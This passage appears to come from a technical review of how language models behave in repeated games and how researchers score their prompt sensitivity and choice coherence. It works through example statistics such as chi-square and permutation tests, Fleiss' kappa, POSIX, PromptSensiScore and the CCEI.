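In one task, Foster told each model to choose a letter with a stated probability. Each model made ten decisions in a row, either with a list of its earlier choices or, as a control, without one. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model chose the named letter when the stated probability was one half.

| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
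| Gemma 4 31B | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 66 | 50 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88 | 65 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37 | 49 |

Five of the six models came close to the requested half by alternating. They switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 per cent of the time, so an observer who always guessed "the other letter" would have been right at least 80 per cent of the time. Independent draws would switch 50 per cent of the time, and Nemotron, the sixth model, switched 41 per cent of the time.

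Their totals were also too regular for fair draws. Ten fair draws split exactly five and five with probability 252/1,024, or about 25 per cent, so about 12 of 48 sequences should split evenly. All 48 of Gemma's sequences did, as did 46 of Qwen's.

Alternating can't produce a share of one third. At that probability, Gemma and Qwen filled a quota instead, choosing the named letter exactly three times in 44 and 41 of their 48 sequences. Independent draws would again give about 12 such sequences. The quota method mostly failed at the other unequal probabilities. Across all eight unequal probabilities, Gemma chose the less likely letter 361 times, against an expected 666. At least 132 of those choices came from the sequences at one third, so at most 229 came from the other seven probabilities, where independent draws would give about 506. Nemotron and the three commercial models kept choosing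 the likelier letter almost every time.

If the user wants a certain share over ten decisions, filling a quota is a reasonable reading of the instruction, because it hits the target more reliably than chance would. But it is a poor way to play matching pennies, because an opponent who knows the quota and has seen the first nine choices can work out the tenth.

### Counting transitions

In rock-paper-scissors, researchers often describe a move by its relation to the player's previous one. The player can stay (Rock, then Rock), upgrade to the move that beats the previous one (Rock, then Paper) or downgrade to the move that loses to it (Rock, then Scissors). A 50-round match has 49 such transitions. Here is an invented example, with the counts we would expect in brackets if the last result made no difference:

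| Last round | Stay | Upgrade | Downgrade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 12 (6.9) | 3 (6.9) | 2 (3.1) | 17 |
| Tie | 5 (6.5) | 8 (6.5) | 3 (2.9) | 16 |
| Loss | 3 (6.5) | 9 (6.5) | 4 (2.9) | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 9 | 49 |

Each expected count is its row total times its column total, divided by 49. The chi-square test that Foster used to compare prompt variants works here too. With O for the observed counts and E for the expected ones, the statistic is

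χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E ≈ 10.2

A table with three rows and three columns has (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom, for which the 5 per cent threshold is 9.49. The result is therefore significant, with a p-value of about 0.036. But that p-value comes from a smooth curve that approximates the statistic's true distribution well only when the expected counts are large enough. A common rule of thumb is that they should be at least 5, and all three expected counts for downgrades are about 3. The result is so close to the threshold that the error in the approximation could change whether it is significant.

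A permutation test calculates the p-value without the curve. It keeps the 49 results in place, shuffles the 49 labels (20 stays, 20 upgrades and 9 downgrades) among them at random, and recalculates χ². After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which χ² was at least as large as the observed value. The shuffled tables have the same row and column totals as the real one, so the test already accounts for the small counts.

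In both tests, a preference for one move can look like a reaction to results. Suppose a player chooses Rock 60 per cent of the time and the other moves 20 per cent each, regardless of past rounds, and the opponent favours Scissors in the same way. Most of the player's wins come from Rock, and Rock is also the likeliest next move. The player will therefore repeat a move after 53 per cent of wins but only 37 per cent of losses, which looks like win-stay, lose-switch. Shuffling the next moves only among rounds with the same previous move removes this problem but makes each group small.

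The counts also give a rough measure of how much an opponent could gain. After a win, the player in the table usually stays, so the opponent should play whatever beats the player's last move. This would have won 12 of the 17 rounds that followed a win and lost 2. The best reply after a tie would have won 8 rounds and lost 5, and the best reply after a loss would have won 9 and lost 3. Together, these replies would have put the opponent 19 wins ahead over 49 rounds. But they are chosen in hindsight, which would give a lead of about 10 even against a perfectly random player. Splitting the data in two, as Foster did, avoids this overestimate.

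### A habit that wins and loses

Zheng and colleagues used these three types of transition in their June 2025 tournament. Each of the six models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, played every other model and a copy of itself three times, with 50 rounds per match. That makes 63 matches and 126 sequences of moves. The paper's appendix gives a total of 45 matches, which is the number without the matches against copies.

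In chi-square tests, the next move depended on the last result in 63 of 126 model sequences (50 per cent) and 36 of 90 human sequences (40 per cent). At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about six and five such results, respectively. History dependence was therefore common in both groups, but the difference between them could be due to chance. A preference for one move could also have inflated the human figure more than the model figure, because people more often had such a preference.

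The groups differed more clearly in which patterns they used. Some people stayed after winning and changed after losing, while others did the reverse. The models mostly downgraded after a loss, and GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70 per cent of the time. The Claude models often downgraded even after a win.

Downgrading after a loss is the best reply to an opponent who repeats winning moves. If Paper has just lost to Scissors and the opponent plays Scissors again, Rock wins. But if the opponent downgrades after winning, they switch from Scissors to Paper, and Rock loses. Zheng and colleagues tested the models against both kinds of opponent, using programs that followed their rule 80 per cent of the time after a win or a loss and moved at random after a tie. The table gives the model's wins minus the program's wins, on average.

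| Player | Program that stays after winning and upgrades after losing | Program that downgrades after winning and stays after losing |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Six models, average | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |

The models kept downgrading after losses against both programs, which explains much of the result. Against the second program, a player who always downgrades after a loss loses the next round 80 per cent of the time and wins it only 10 per cent. People changed their play, staying after wins over 20 percentage points more often against the second program than against the first, which is the right response to an opponent that repeats losing moves.

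The averages for individual models are less reliable because each comes from only three matches. A random player's average could easily be 7 wins above or below zero. DeepSeek-R1's heavy losses are well outside that range, and without them the models' average against the second program would be −3.7.

This comparison helps distinguish adaptation, where a player changes its responses to earn more points against each opponent, from habit, where it responds the same way to all of them. A habit can look like skill against an opponent it happens to suit, so a model's success is weak evidence of adaptation unless the model has been tested against at least two opponents that call for opposite responses.

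### Adapting over 300 rounds

Newer models did much better in longer games. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 300-round games against 15 programs, with 20 games per program. They compared the results with an existing set of 129,087 choices by 411 people. Seven of the programs followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time, such as upgrading their own last move. The other eight predicted the player's next move from patterns in the player's moves and always countered it. One of these counted what the player did after each result, using the kind of table shown above.

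Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the fixed rules overall, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end, people's win rates were similar. No player could exploit the most complex fixed rule, which combined the last result with the program's previous change of move. Against the two hardest pattern-seeking programs, people and the open model GPT OSS 120B won less often than they would have by playing at random, so their habits lowered their win rates. The other three models did slightly better than random play.

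To describe how each player used the history, the researchers had AlphaEvolve search for short programs that predicted the player's next move. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write and improve programs. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49, meaning it typically gave Gemini's actual move a probability of about 49 per cent. A player without any pattern would give a score of one third. When the researchers multiplied the game's payoffs by ten, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, the score was 0.46.

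All the programs learned the value of each move from past rewards and predicted the opponent's next move. They differed in how much of the opponent's play they tracked. Those for people and GPT OSS 120B counted only how often the opponent chose each move. The Gemini programs counted which move followed which, and GPT-5.1's program used the opponent's last two moves. All except GPT-5.1's also included a tendency to repeat the player's own last move, so a player can adapt usefully and still have a habit that an opponent could exploit. The researchers present these programs as hypotheses that fit the data and do not claim that the models calculate this way internally.

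The comparison with people was uneven. In every round, the models received the full record, with each result labelled, and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the moves and result after each round and had to remember earlier ones. Part of the models' advantage could therefore come from having the full record. The paper discloses that the researchers all worked for Google, which makes the Gemini models.

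The same differences make it hard to say how much the models improved after the 2025 tournament. The 300-round games used newer models, but they also lasted six times as long and drew the models' attention to the opponent's strategy. Model progress must still explain part of the improvement over earlier work. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues cite a ten-round experiment from 2024 in which GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

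### Inferring a rule and continuing it

A model can benefit from a rough idea of an opponent's rule even if it can't identify the rule exactly or follow it. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested those last two abilities in the study with the 19 listed strategies. On average, all seven models were worse at identifying players who followed rules than players with fixed probabilities, although the difference for GPT-5 was not statistically significant. An ordinary statistical program identified every player correctly from the same records by picking the strategy that made the observed moves most probable, so the records did contain enough information.

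Four of the models also had to continue a 1,000-round game for another 1,000 rounds in the style of both players. A continuation can contain the right proportion of each move and still follow the wrong rule. Of 282 strategies that the models identified wrongly, 42 per cent produced overall shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors within 0.02 of the true player's in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). A researcher who simulates a person's play with a model and checks only how often each move appears would miss these errors.

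Mistakes in a long continuation can build up, because each wrong move changes the history for the next one. The researchers removed this effect by giving the models the true history and asking for only the next move. The rules involve no chance, so a perfect player would score 100 per cent.

| Model | All games | Games in which the model named the strategy correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 93% | 97% |
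| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 53% | 67% |

The two weaker set-ups gave the wrong move about a third of the time even when they had named the right rule, although each rule depended only on the opponent's last move. When the rules used the last two rounds, DeepSeek with reasoning still identified most of the players but followed their rules less reliably. In a separate task with one player and no game, most models did much worse when the next symbol depended on the previous eight, and giving them the exact probabilities didn't consistently help.

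The continuation prompt may have lowered the scores. Its instructions were not to repeat short patterns and to avoid long runs of one move unless the strategy strongly implied them. But a player who copies the opponent's last move will keep playing Rock against one who always plays Rock. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might have done better with more time to reason.

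### Forgiveness and the length of the record

Researchers studying the effect of history in the prisoner's dilemma usually examine how a player responds to a defection. Fontana and colleagues scored retaliation and forgiveness separately. A player is retaliatory if it tends to defect immediately after the other player's unprovoked defection, and forgiving if it tends to cooperate again after a defection. Its forgiveness score falls if it keeps defecting once the other player has returned to cooperation.

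Their three models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, played games of 100 rounds against opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving and retaliated little as long as the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 was mostly uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 defected permanently after one defection by its opponent, so responses to defection varied considerably even among models of about the same period.

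A model couldn't earn points by forgiving its opponent in this experiment. The opponent's moves were random, so nothing the model did could affect later rounds, and defecting was the best move every time. The prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, and by that standard Llama 3's behaviour was the most successful kind. A model that behaved this way, or defected permanently like GPT-4, would lose points only against an opponent who responds to its moves.

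Fontana and colleagues were also early to test the effect of how many past rounds the prompt includes. Many previous experiments had lasted only a few rounds, which they argue gave models little chance to recognise an opponent's pattern. They used an opponent who always defected, and compared prompts containing only the most recent rounds with prompts containing the whole game. A model that has seen enough rounds to recognise such an opponent should defect too, so continued cooperation suggests that the model is not using the record well.

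More history doesn't reliably help newer models either. All seven models in Wang, Wang and colleagues' study were worse at identifying fixed-probability players from 1,000 rounds than from 100, and nearly all were also worse at identifying rule-followers. With reasoning off, DeepSeek recognised 42 per cent of rule-followers from 100 rounds but 14 per cent from 1,000. With reasoning on, its rate fell only from 82 to 78 per cent. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell during the 300-round games, and Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues suspect that it could not handle the growing record.

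In such games, the prompt gets longer with each round, so a change late in the game could come from what happened in earlier rounds or from the amount of text. An experimenter could test this by asking the model for its round-250 move twice, once with the record of all 249 earlier rounds and once with only the last 50. If the opponent is a program whose rule uses only the last round or two, 50 rounds should be enough to find the pattern. If the model plays better with the shorter record, the length of the text is a more likely cause of a late decline in play than a change of strategy.

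## Scores for agreement and sensitivity

To compare models or prompts, researchers often reduce many runs to a single score. Different scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same replies, so it helps to apply them to one small example. Suppose a model plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ten times under each of three equivalent prompts, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Cooperated | Defected | Most common move |
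|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Cooperate |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | Defect |

The model cooperated in 18 of the 30 runs, but this average of 60 per cent describes none of the three prompts.

### Agreement and entropy

Pairwise agreement is the probability that two different runs produced the same move. If n_c of the n runs under one prompt chose move c, it is

A = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (n(n − 1))

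For prompt 1 this gives (9 × 8 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.80. Prompt 2 gives 0.64 and prompt 3 gives 0.80, for an average of 0.75. If two different prompts have move shares p and q, a run of one agrees with a run of the other with probability Σ p_c q_c. This probability is 0.74 for prompts 1 and 2, 0.18 for 1 and 3, and 0.26 for 2 and 3, for an average of 0.39. Without a prompt effect, the two averages would be about equal, so the 0.39 is informative mainly in comparison with the 0.75.

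Agreement can be calculated from the moves alone and ranges from 0 to 1, but the level expected by chance depends on the number of options. A model that picks evenly at random agrees with itself half the time with two options and a ninth of the time with nine. An agreement of 0.6 is therefore close to chance in a prisoner's dilemma, which has two options, but far above chance in a test with nine. The total agreement rate, which counts only prompts whose runs all match, would be zero here because no prompt produced ten identical moves.

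Normalised entropy measures how evenly the choices are spread over k options:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c / ln k

Entropy is 0 if the model always makes the same move and 1 if it uses all the moves equally. The values for the three prompts are 0.47, 0.72 and 0.47. Prompts 1 and 3 have the same entropy and the same agreement, although the model nearly always cooperates under one and nearly always defects under the other. These scores measure only repeatability when they are calculated separately for each prompt.

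### Correcting for chance

Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement among several raters, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the average observed agreement, and E is the agreement we would expect if every move were drawn at random from the overall shares. In the example, A is 0.75 and E is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so κ is 0.48. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

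Statisticians use kappa when several raters classify many items, as when doctors diagnose the same patients. It is high when the doctors agree about each patient but the diagnoses differ between patients. Here the prompts correspond to the patients and the runs to the doctors, so a high kappa means that the prompt strongly affects the move. It would therefore be a mistake to call this model moderately consistent. If the model had cooperated in six of ten runs under every prompt, kappa would have been −0.11.

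To measure consistency with kappa, a researcher has to treat the games as items and the prompts as raters. This requires many games. With a single game and n raters, the formula gives −1/(n − 1) however much the raters disagree, and 0/0 if they all agree.

Kappa can also be low when one move is very common. Suppose a model plays 100 games under two prompts. It cooperates under both prompts in 90 games and under only one of them in the other 10. The agreement is 0.90, but E is 0.905, so κ is −0.05. Kappa is a fair measure of whether agreement exceeds chance, but the share of games in which the move changed, here 10 per cent, better shows how often rewording changes the move.

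### Distances, spread and the worst case

The total variation distance compares two choice distributions directly:

D = ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no move in common. With two moves, it is the difference in cooperation rates, which Ye and colleagues averaged over four programs. In the example, the distances are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, and their average is 0.53.

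Random variation alone produces a positive distance. If the model's true cooperation rate were 60 per cent under every prompt, ten runs per prompt would still give an average distance of about 0.17, so a distance is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the pooled choices minus the average entropy for each prompt, here 0.97 − 0.55 = 0.42. It is also zero only when all the distributions match, but it gives more weight to changes in probabilities near 0 and 1. A shift in cooperation from 89 to 99 per cent gives a divergence about five times as large as a shift from 50 to 60 per cent. It is therefore useful when rare moves matter, such as an occasional defection by a model that normally cooperates.

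The spread between the highest and lowest cooperation rates is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Like the average distance, it includes random variation. The worst case on a benchmark is the lowest accuracy, but in a game it depends on which move is considered bad. A user who wants cooperation would report 10 per cent cooperation as the worst case, while someone worried that opponents will exploit the model might choose 90 per cent.

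Another measure, the performance drop rate, divides the fall in a score by the original score. The result depends on which prompt counts as the original. Changing from prompt 1 to prompt 3 gives a drop of 89 per cent, while changing from prompt 3 to prompt 1 gives minus 800 per cent. The measure suits a benchmark with a standard prompt, but there is often no reason to treat one wording of a game as the original.

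### Ranking several models

If the aim is to find out which of several models cooperates most, the order may matter more than the exact rates. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of m models under two prompts. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks, and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

Spearman's ρ runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Suppose three more models cooperate 70, 50 and 30 per cent of the time under every prompt. The model in the example ranks first under prompt 1, with 90 per cent, and last under prompt 3, with 10 per cent. Its rank changes by three places and each of the others moves by one, so Σ d² is 12 and ρ is −0.2. The correlation is negative even though only one model's cooperation rate changed.

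Rank correlation measures how stable a comparison between models is, but it can't measure the consistency of any single model. If a new prompt lowered every model's cooperation rate by 20 percentage points, the rank correlation between the old and new prompts would be 1, even though every model was sensitive to the change.

### Entropy over rewordings

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) proposes two scores for classification tasks. To measure the first, sensitivity, the researchers have a language model rewrite the task description into 30 versions. The model under test classifies each text under every version. The researchers average its answers to each text over the 30 versions, calculate the normalised entropy of that average, and then average the entropies over all the texts. They don't need to know the correct labels.

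In the example, the sensitivity score across all 30 runs is 0.97. But a model that cooperated in six of ten runs under every prompt would get the same score, because its pooled shares would be the same. Errica and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using temperature zero and a fixed seed. For a model that doesn't allow greedy decoding, the score would combine prompt sensitivity with run-to-run variability.

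Their second score compares a model's answers to two different texts that belong in the same class. They call it consistency, though this report uses that word in another sense. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the averaged answers to the two texts. Suppose that, over the 30 versions, a model labels one question about people "person" 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and otherwise labels both "entity". The consistency of the pair is 0.7. Low consistency suggests that particular texts cause the difficulty, while high consistency together with high sensitivity suggests that rewording causes similar errors throughout the class.

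Neither score measures accuracy. A model that always gives the same label has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1, and one that guesses all labels equally often at random has about 1 on both. On a seven-class set from Web of Science, Llama-3-70B had a sensitivity of 0.04 and a consistency of 0.48. It rarely changed its answer to a given text but often gave different answers to texts of the same class.

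High sensitivity can also be a sign that the prompt doesn't specify the task clearly. In a test where models sort questions by the kind of answer they need, the ten questions on which Llama-3-70B was most sensitive all asked for dates, such as when the telephone was invented. The correct class was "number", but the prompt hadn't made that clear. After Errica and colleagues added a sentence saying that dates counted as numbers, the share of correct answers to these ten questions rose from 51 to 86 per cent over the 30 versions of the prompt. They chose the sentence after seeing these questions, so the gain on other questions might be smaller.

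### POSIX

In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) object to measuring sensitivity by changes in accuracy, because accuracy is zero both for a model that gives the same wrong answer to every rewording and for one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Their index instead measures how much changing the prompt alters the probability of a reply.

The model first writes one reply, yⱼ, to each of N equivalent prompts, xⱼ. The researchers then calculate how probable each reply would have been under every other prompt, and average the differences:

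ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

Lⱼ is the number of tokens in the reply. The POSIX score is the average of ψ over all questions. Its minimum is 0, and it has no upper limit.

In the example, suppose the model answers with a single token, the observed shares are its true probabilities, and the replies are cooperate, cooperate and defect. The first reply has a probability of 0.9 under its own prompt and 0.1 under prompt 3, a log difference of 2.20. The average over all six comparisons is 1.37, so changing the prompt typically changes the probability of a reply by a factor of about 4. POSIX also counts changes in probability that leave the move the same. If one prompt gave cooperation a probability of 0.99 and another 0.60, greedy decoding would choose cooperation both times, but ψ would be 0.50.

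When a model reasons before it moves, dividing by length means that even a large change in the move would hardly affect the score. Suppose a reply has 300 tokens and the prompt affects only the last one, which names the move, with a log difference of 2.20. That reply then adds only 0.007 to the average.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-7B scored 1.12 for template changes, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. The index covered five tokens of each reply, so part of the template effect may come from the form of the answer rather than the choice of letter. Adding one worked example reduced Mistral-7B's template score from 1.22 to 0.20, which fits this explanation, but the score of its instruction-tuned version fell only from 1.46 to 1.39.

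POSIX also requires calculating the probability of a given text under a different prompt, which many commercial services don't support. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues used 21 versions of each question, which required 420 comparisons per question.

### PromptSensiScore

Liu and Chu checked their mathematical bound against PromptSensiScore, an index from *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). For each question, let Yᵢ be 1 if the model answers correctly under prompt i and 0 if it doesn't. The question's score is the average of |Yᵢ − Yⱼ| over all pairs of prompts, and PromptSensiScore is the average of these scores over all questions. If a model fails under one of 12 prompts, 11 of the 66 pairs differ and the question scores 0.17. If it fails under three, 27 pairs differ and the score is 0.41.

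The highest possible score for a question is 1 with two prompts, 0.67 with three and 0.55 with twelve. But adding prompts of the same kind doesn't change the expected score, so averages over many questions are comparable even if the numbers of prompts differ. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. At that level, switching prompts changes whether the answer is right on fewer than one question in ten, on average.

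A low sensitivity score can also mean that a model fails consistently. On the HumanEval programming problems, Llama-3-70B scored 0.07 with an average accuracy of 71 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 0.15 with 80 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues found that on the harder problems, Llama tended to fail under every prompt, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some of them. A user who can try several wordings might well prefer GPT-4o.

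For replies without a right answer, Y can be a quality score from a judge. On Arena Hard Auto, a set of difficult requests, rewriting the prompt changed the judged quality by 0.25 to 0.27 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.275 between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Rewriting therefore seems to matter about as much as using a much larger model, but noise in the judge's scores could account for part of both figures. Having the judge score two of the model's replies to the same prompt would provide a baseline.

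In a game with two moves, Y can be the rate of cooperation under each prompt. The formula then gives the average total variation distance, which is 0.53 in the example. This calculation doesn't require labeling either move as correct.

### Choosing a score for a game

The scores have different requirements, and not all of them suit a game without a right answer.

| Score | Token probabilities needed? | Right answers needed? | Use with a game |
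|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or entropy for each prompt | No | No | Measures repeatability |
| Fleiss' kappa | No | No | Measures consistency only over many games |
| Distance between distributions | No | No | Suitable, with enough runs |
| Spread or worst case | No | For accuracy | Suitable if the frequency of a move replaces accuracy |
| Rank correlation | No | For accuracy | Compares several models |
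| Errica and colleagues' sensitivity | No | No | Includes run-to-run variability |
| Errica and colleagues' consistency | No | Yes | Needs a rule for which games call for the same move |
| POSIX | Yes | No | Suitable for one-token moves |
| PromptSensiScore | No | Yes, or quality scores | Needs a move's frequency in place of correctness |

A model can easily get perfect scores while ignoring the question. If it always answers A, its answers have perfect agreement and zero entropy. But if A means cooperation in half of the prompts and defection in the other half, the model's move changes whenever the labels are swapped. Researchers have to convert letters into moves before calculating any score, or this extreme sensitivity to labels will look like perfect consistency.

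Low agreement is correct in games that call for mixed strategies. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player scores 0.33 for agreement and 1 for entropy, but 0 for the distance between prompts. The distance from the equilibrium is also useful, because it is 0 for this player and 0.67 for one who always plays Rock.

How a program handles refusals and unreadable replies can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the nine defections under prompt 3 were really refusals. If the program drops them, only one reply remains, a cooperation, so the cooperation rates become 90, 80 and 100 per cent and the model looks consistent. If the program records refusals as defections, the rates are 90, 80 and 10 per cent again. Errica and colleagues avoid both errors by adding a separate class for invalid replies. With that class, the distance between prompts 1 and 3 is 0.9.

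All these scores also assume that the prompts are equivalent. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each and recorded whether models answered them correctly. One original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet. A rewording asks for the "geographical location", which no longer makes clear that the answer should be a city. Llama 3.1 got the original right and the rewording wrong, partly because the rewording was less clear.

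### Coherence between different choices

A model can repeat each of its choices perfectly even when no ranking of the options could explain them. If it always picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, every agreement score would be perfect, but its preferences would form a cycle. Someone could exploit such a model by charging it a small fee to swap X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, which would leave it with the option it started with and less money. Economists have developed tests for this kind of incoherence, which examine choices between different sets of options.

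Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied one of these tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices varied. There were four sets of 25 tasks, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for the model and money for another person; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set 100 times.

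If a buyer chooses bundle X when Y is affordable, the choice reveals that X is at least as good as Y. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions in chains of such choices. If a chain shows that X is at least as good as Y, the buyer must never choose Y when X costs less. By Afriat's theorem, a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function could explain them all.

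Suppose good A costs 1 point and good B costs 2, and a buyer spends 100 points on 20 units of A and 40 of B. The prices are then swapped, and the buyer switches to 40 units of A and 20 of B, again buying more of the more expensive good. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 80 points, so each choice reveals a strict preference for the bundle bought, and the two preferences contradict each other.

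The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear if we count a bundle as affordable only when it costs at most e times the budget. Here the CCEI is 0.8. A score of 1 normally means there are no contradictions, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 despite a violation of GARP if a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget.

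The table gives average CCEI scores from the experiment. In one variation, the prompt stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point. In another, the model chose from 11 listed bundles.

| Type of choice | GPT-3.5, original prompt | Prices restated | Eleven options | People, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | 0.980 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.985 |
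| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.967 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | 0.963 |

With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 was more coherent than people. Restating the prices sharply lowered its scores, even though every budget stayed the same. People's scores also fell in some of the tasks, though by less. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result shows that coherence can depend on wording. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that results from such tests vary with the prompt, model, version and domain.

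A buyer can get a high CCEI by following a simple rule. One who spends everything on good A every time scores 1, and so does one who always spends half the points on each good. To check that the tasks could detect random choice, Chen and colleagues simulated random buyers, and 99.9 per cent of them violated GARP. Their estimates of the model's preferences under the original prompt imply that it moved points towards the cheaper good rather than always splitting them equally.

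Repeating the test at higher temperatures hardly changed the scores, but 4.7 per cent of replies were invalid at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8 per cent at 1.0. The researchers excluded these replies, so the scores cover only valid choices. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports similarly high CCEI scores for four other models, between 0.953 and 1.000 for risk and social choices.

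### Testing newer models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models a different set of tests, in which they chose between investments with stated expected returns and standard deviations and answered with a single letter. When one investment had both a higher return and lower risk, every model preferred it. The table gives three of the other scores for six of the models. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

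| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

In the first test, options A and B were the same investment. The score is 1 if the model gives the two letters equal probability and 0 if it always picks the same one. Most of these models strongly favoured one letter. As Buchanan and Foster note, this preference is harmless when the investments are identical. But it could decide a choice between two investments that the model values almost equally.

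Transitivity is the share of testable triples in which a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The scores are high, compared with about 0.5 for random choices, but Buchanan and Foster first averaged each comparison over both orders of the options to remove the preference for a letter or position. Without this correction, a model that always chose the first option could get a perfect score if the options always appeared in the order X, Y, Z. A user who sends only one order may see less coherent choices.

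The last test added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. This shouldn't change the odds between the original pair. If D is the change in the log of those odds, the score is

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

If the odds double, the score is 0.67. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

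Weak preferences make it easier to do well on the first and third tests. A model that chose evenly at random would score 1 on both. Llama 3.1 8B, which did best on both, also responded least to differences in value, with an estimated logit change of 0.039 per unit of utility, compared with 1.482 for Gemma 4. Part of Llama's apparent coherence may therefore come from weak preferences, although Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored well on the third test despite an estimate of 1.044.

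The researchers also reported invalid answers as a separate result. Their completeness index is the probability that a model picks one of the listed letters. It was above 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which assigned about a quarter of its probability to other tokens.

A model that ranks options coherently may still value them incoherently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay for an item given a description of what that person likes. They looked for the single utility function that came closest to each model's answers in examples about flights, flats and hotels, but large inconsistencies remained. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that the strength of preferences is less stable than their order, although the two studies used different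 tasks.

None of these tests involved an opponent whose move affected the outcome. In a game, a choice also depends on what the player expects the other player to do. If a model cooperates less after the reward for mutual cooperation rises, its preferences may be incoherent, or it may now think the other player is less likely to cooperate. Telling the model the probability that the other player will cooperate would help distinguish the two explanations.

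## Separating prompt effects from run noise

The model that cooperated 9, 8 and 1 times in ten runs under each of three prompts sometimes changed its move between runs of the same prompt. It also cooperated much less often under prompt 3 than under the other two. Splitting the variance of its moves into within-prompt and between-prompt parts measures each effect separately. A researcher can use the two estimates to help decide whether to add more runs or more wordings next.

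### Splitting the variance

If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the variance of the moves (their average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p), where p is the cooperation rate. The variance is 0 when the model always makes the same move and highest, at 0.25, when it cooperates half the time.

The distance between one move and the overall mean is the sum of two gaps: from the move to the average for its prompt, and from that average to the overall mean. Squaring the sum gives the two squared gaps plus a term with their product. The product term averages to zero, because the moves above a prompt's average exactly balance the moves below it. This leaves the law of total variance:

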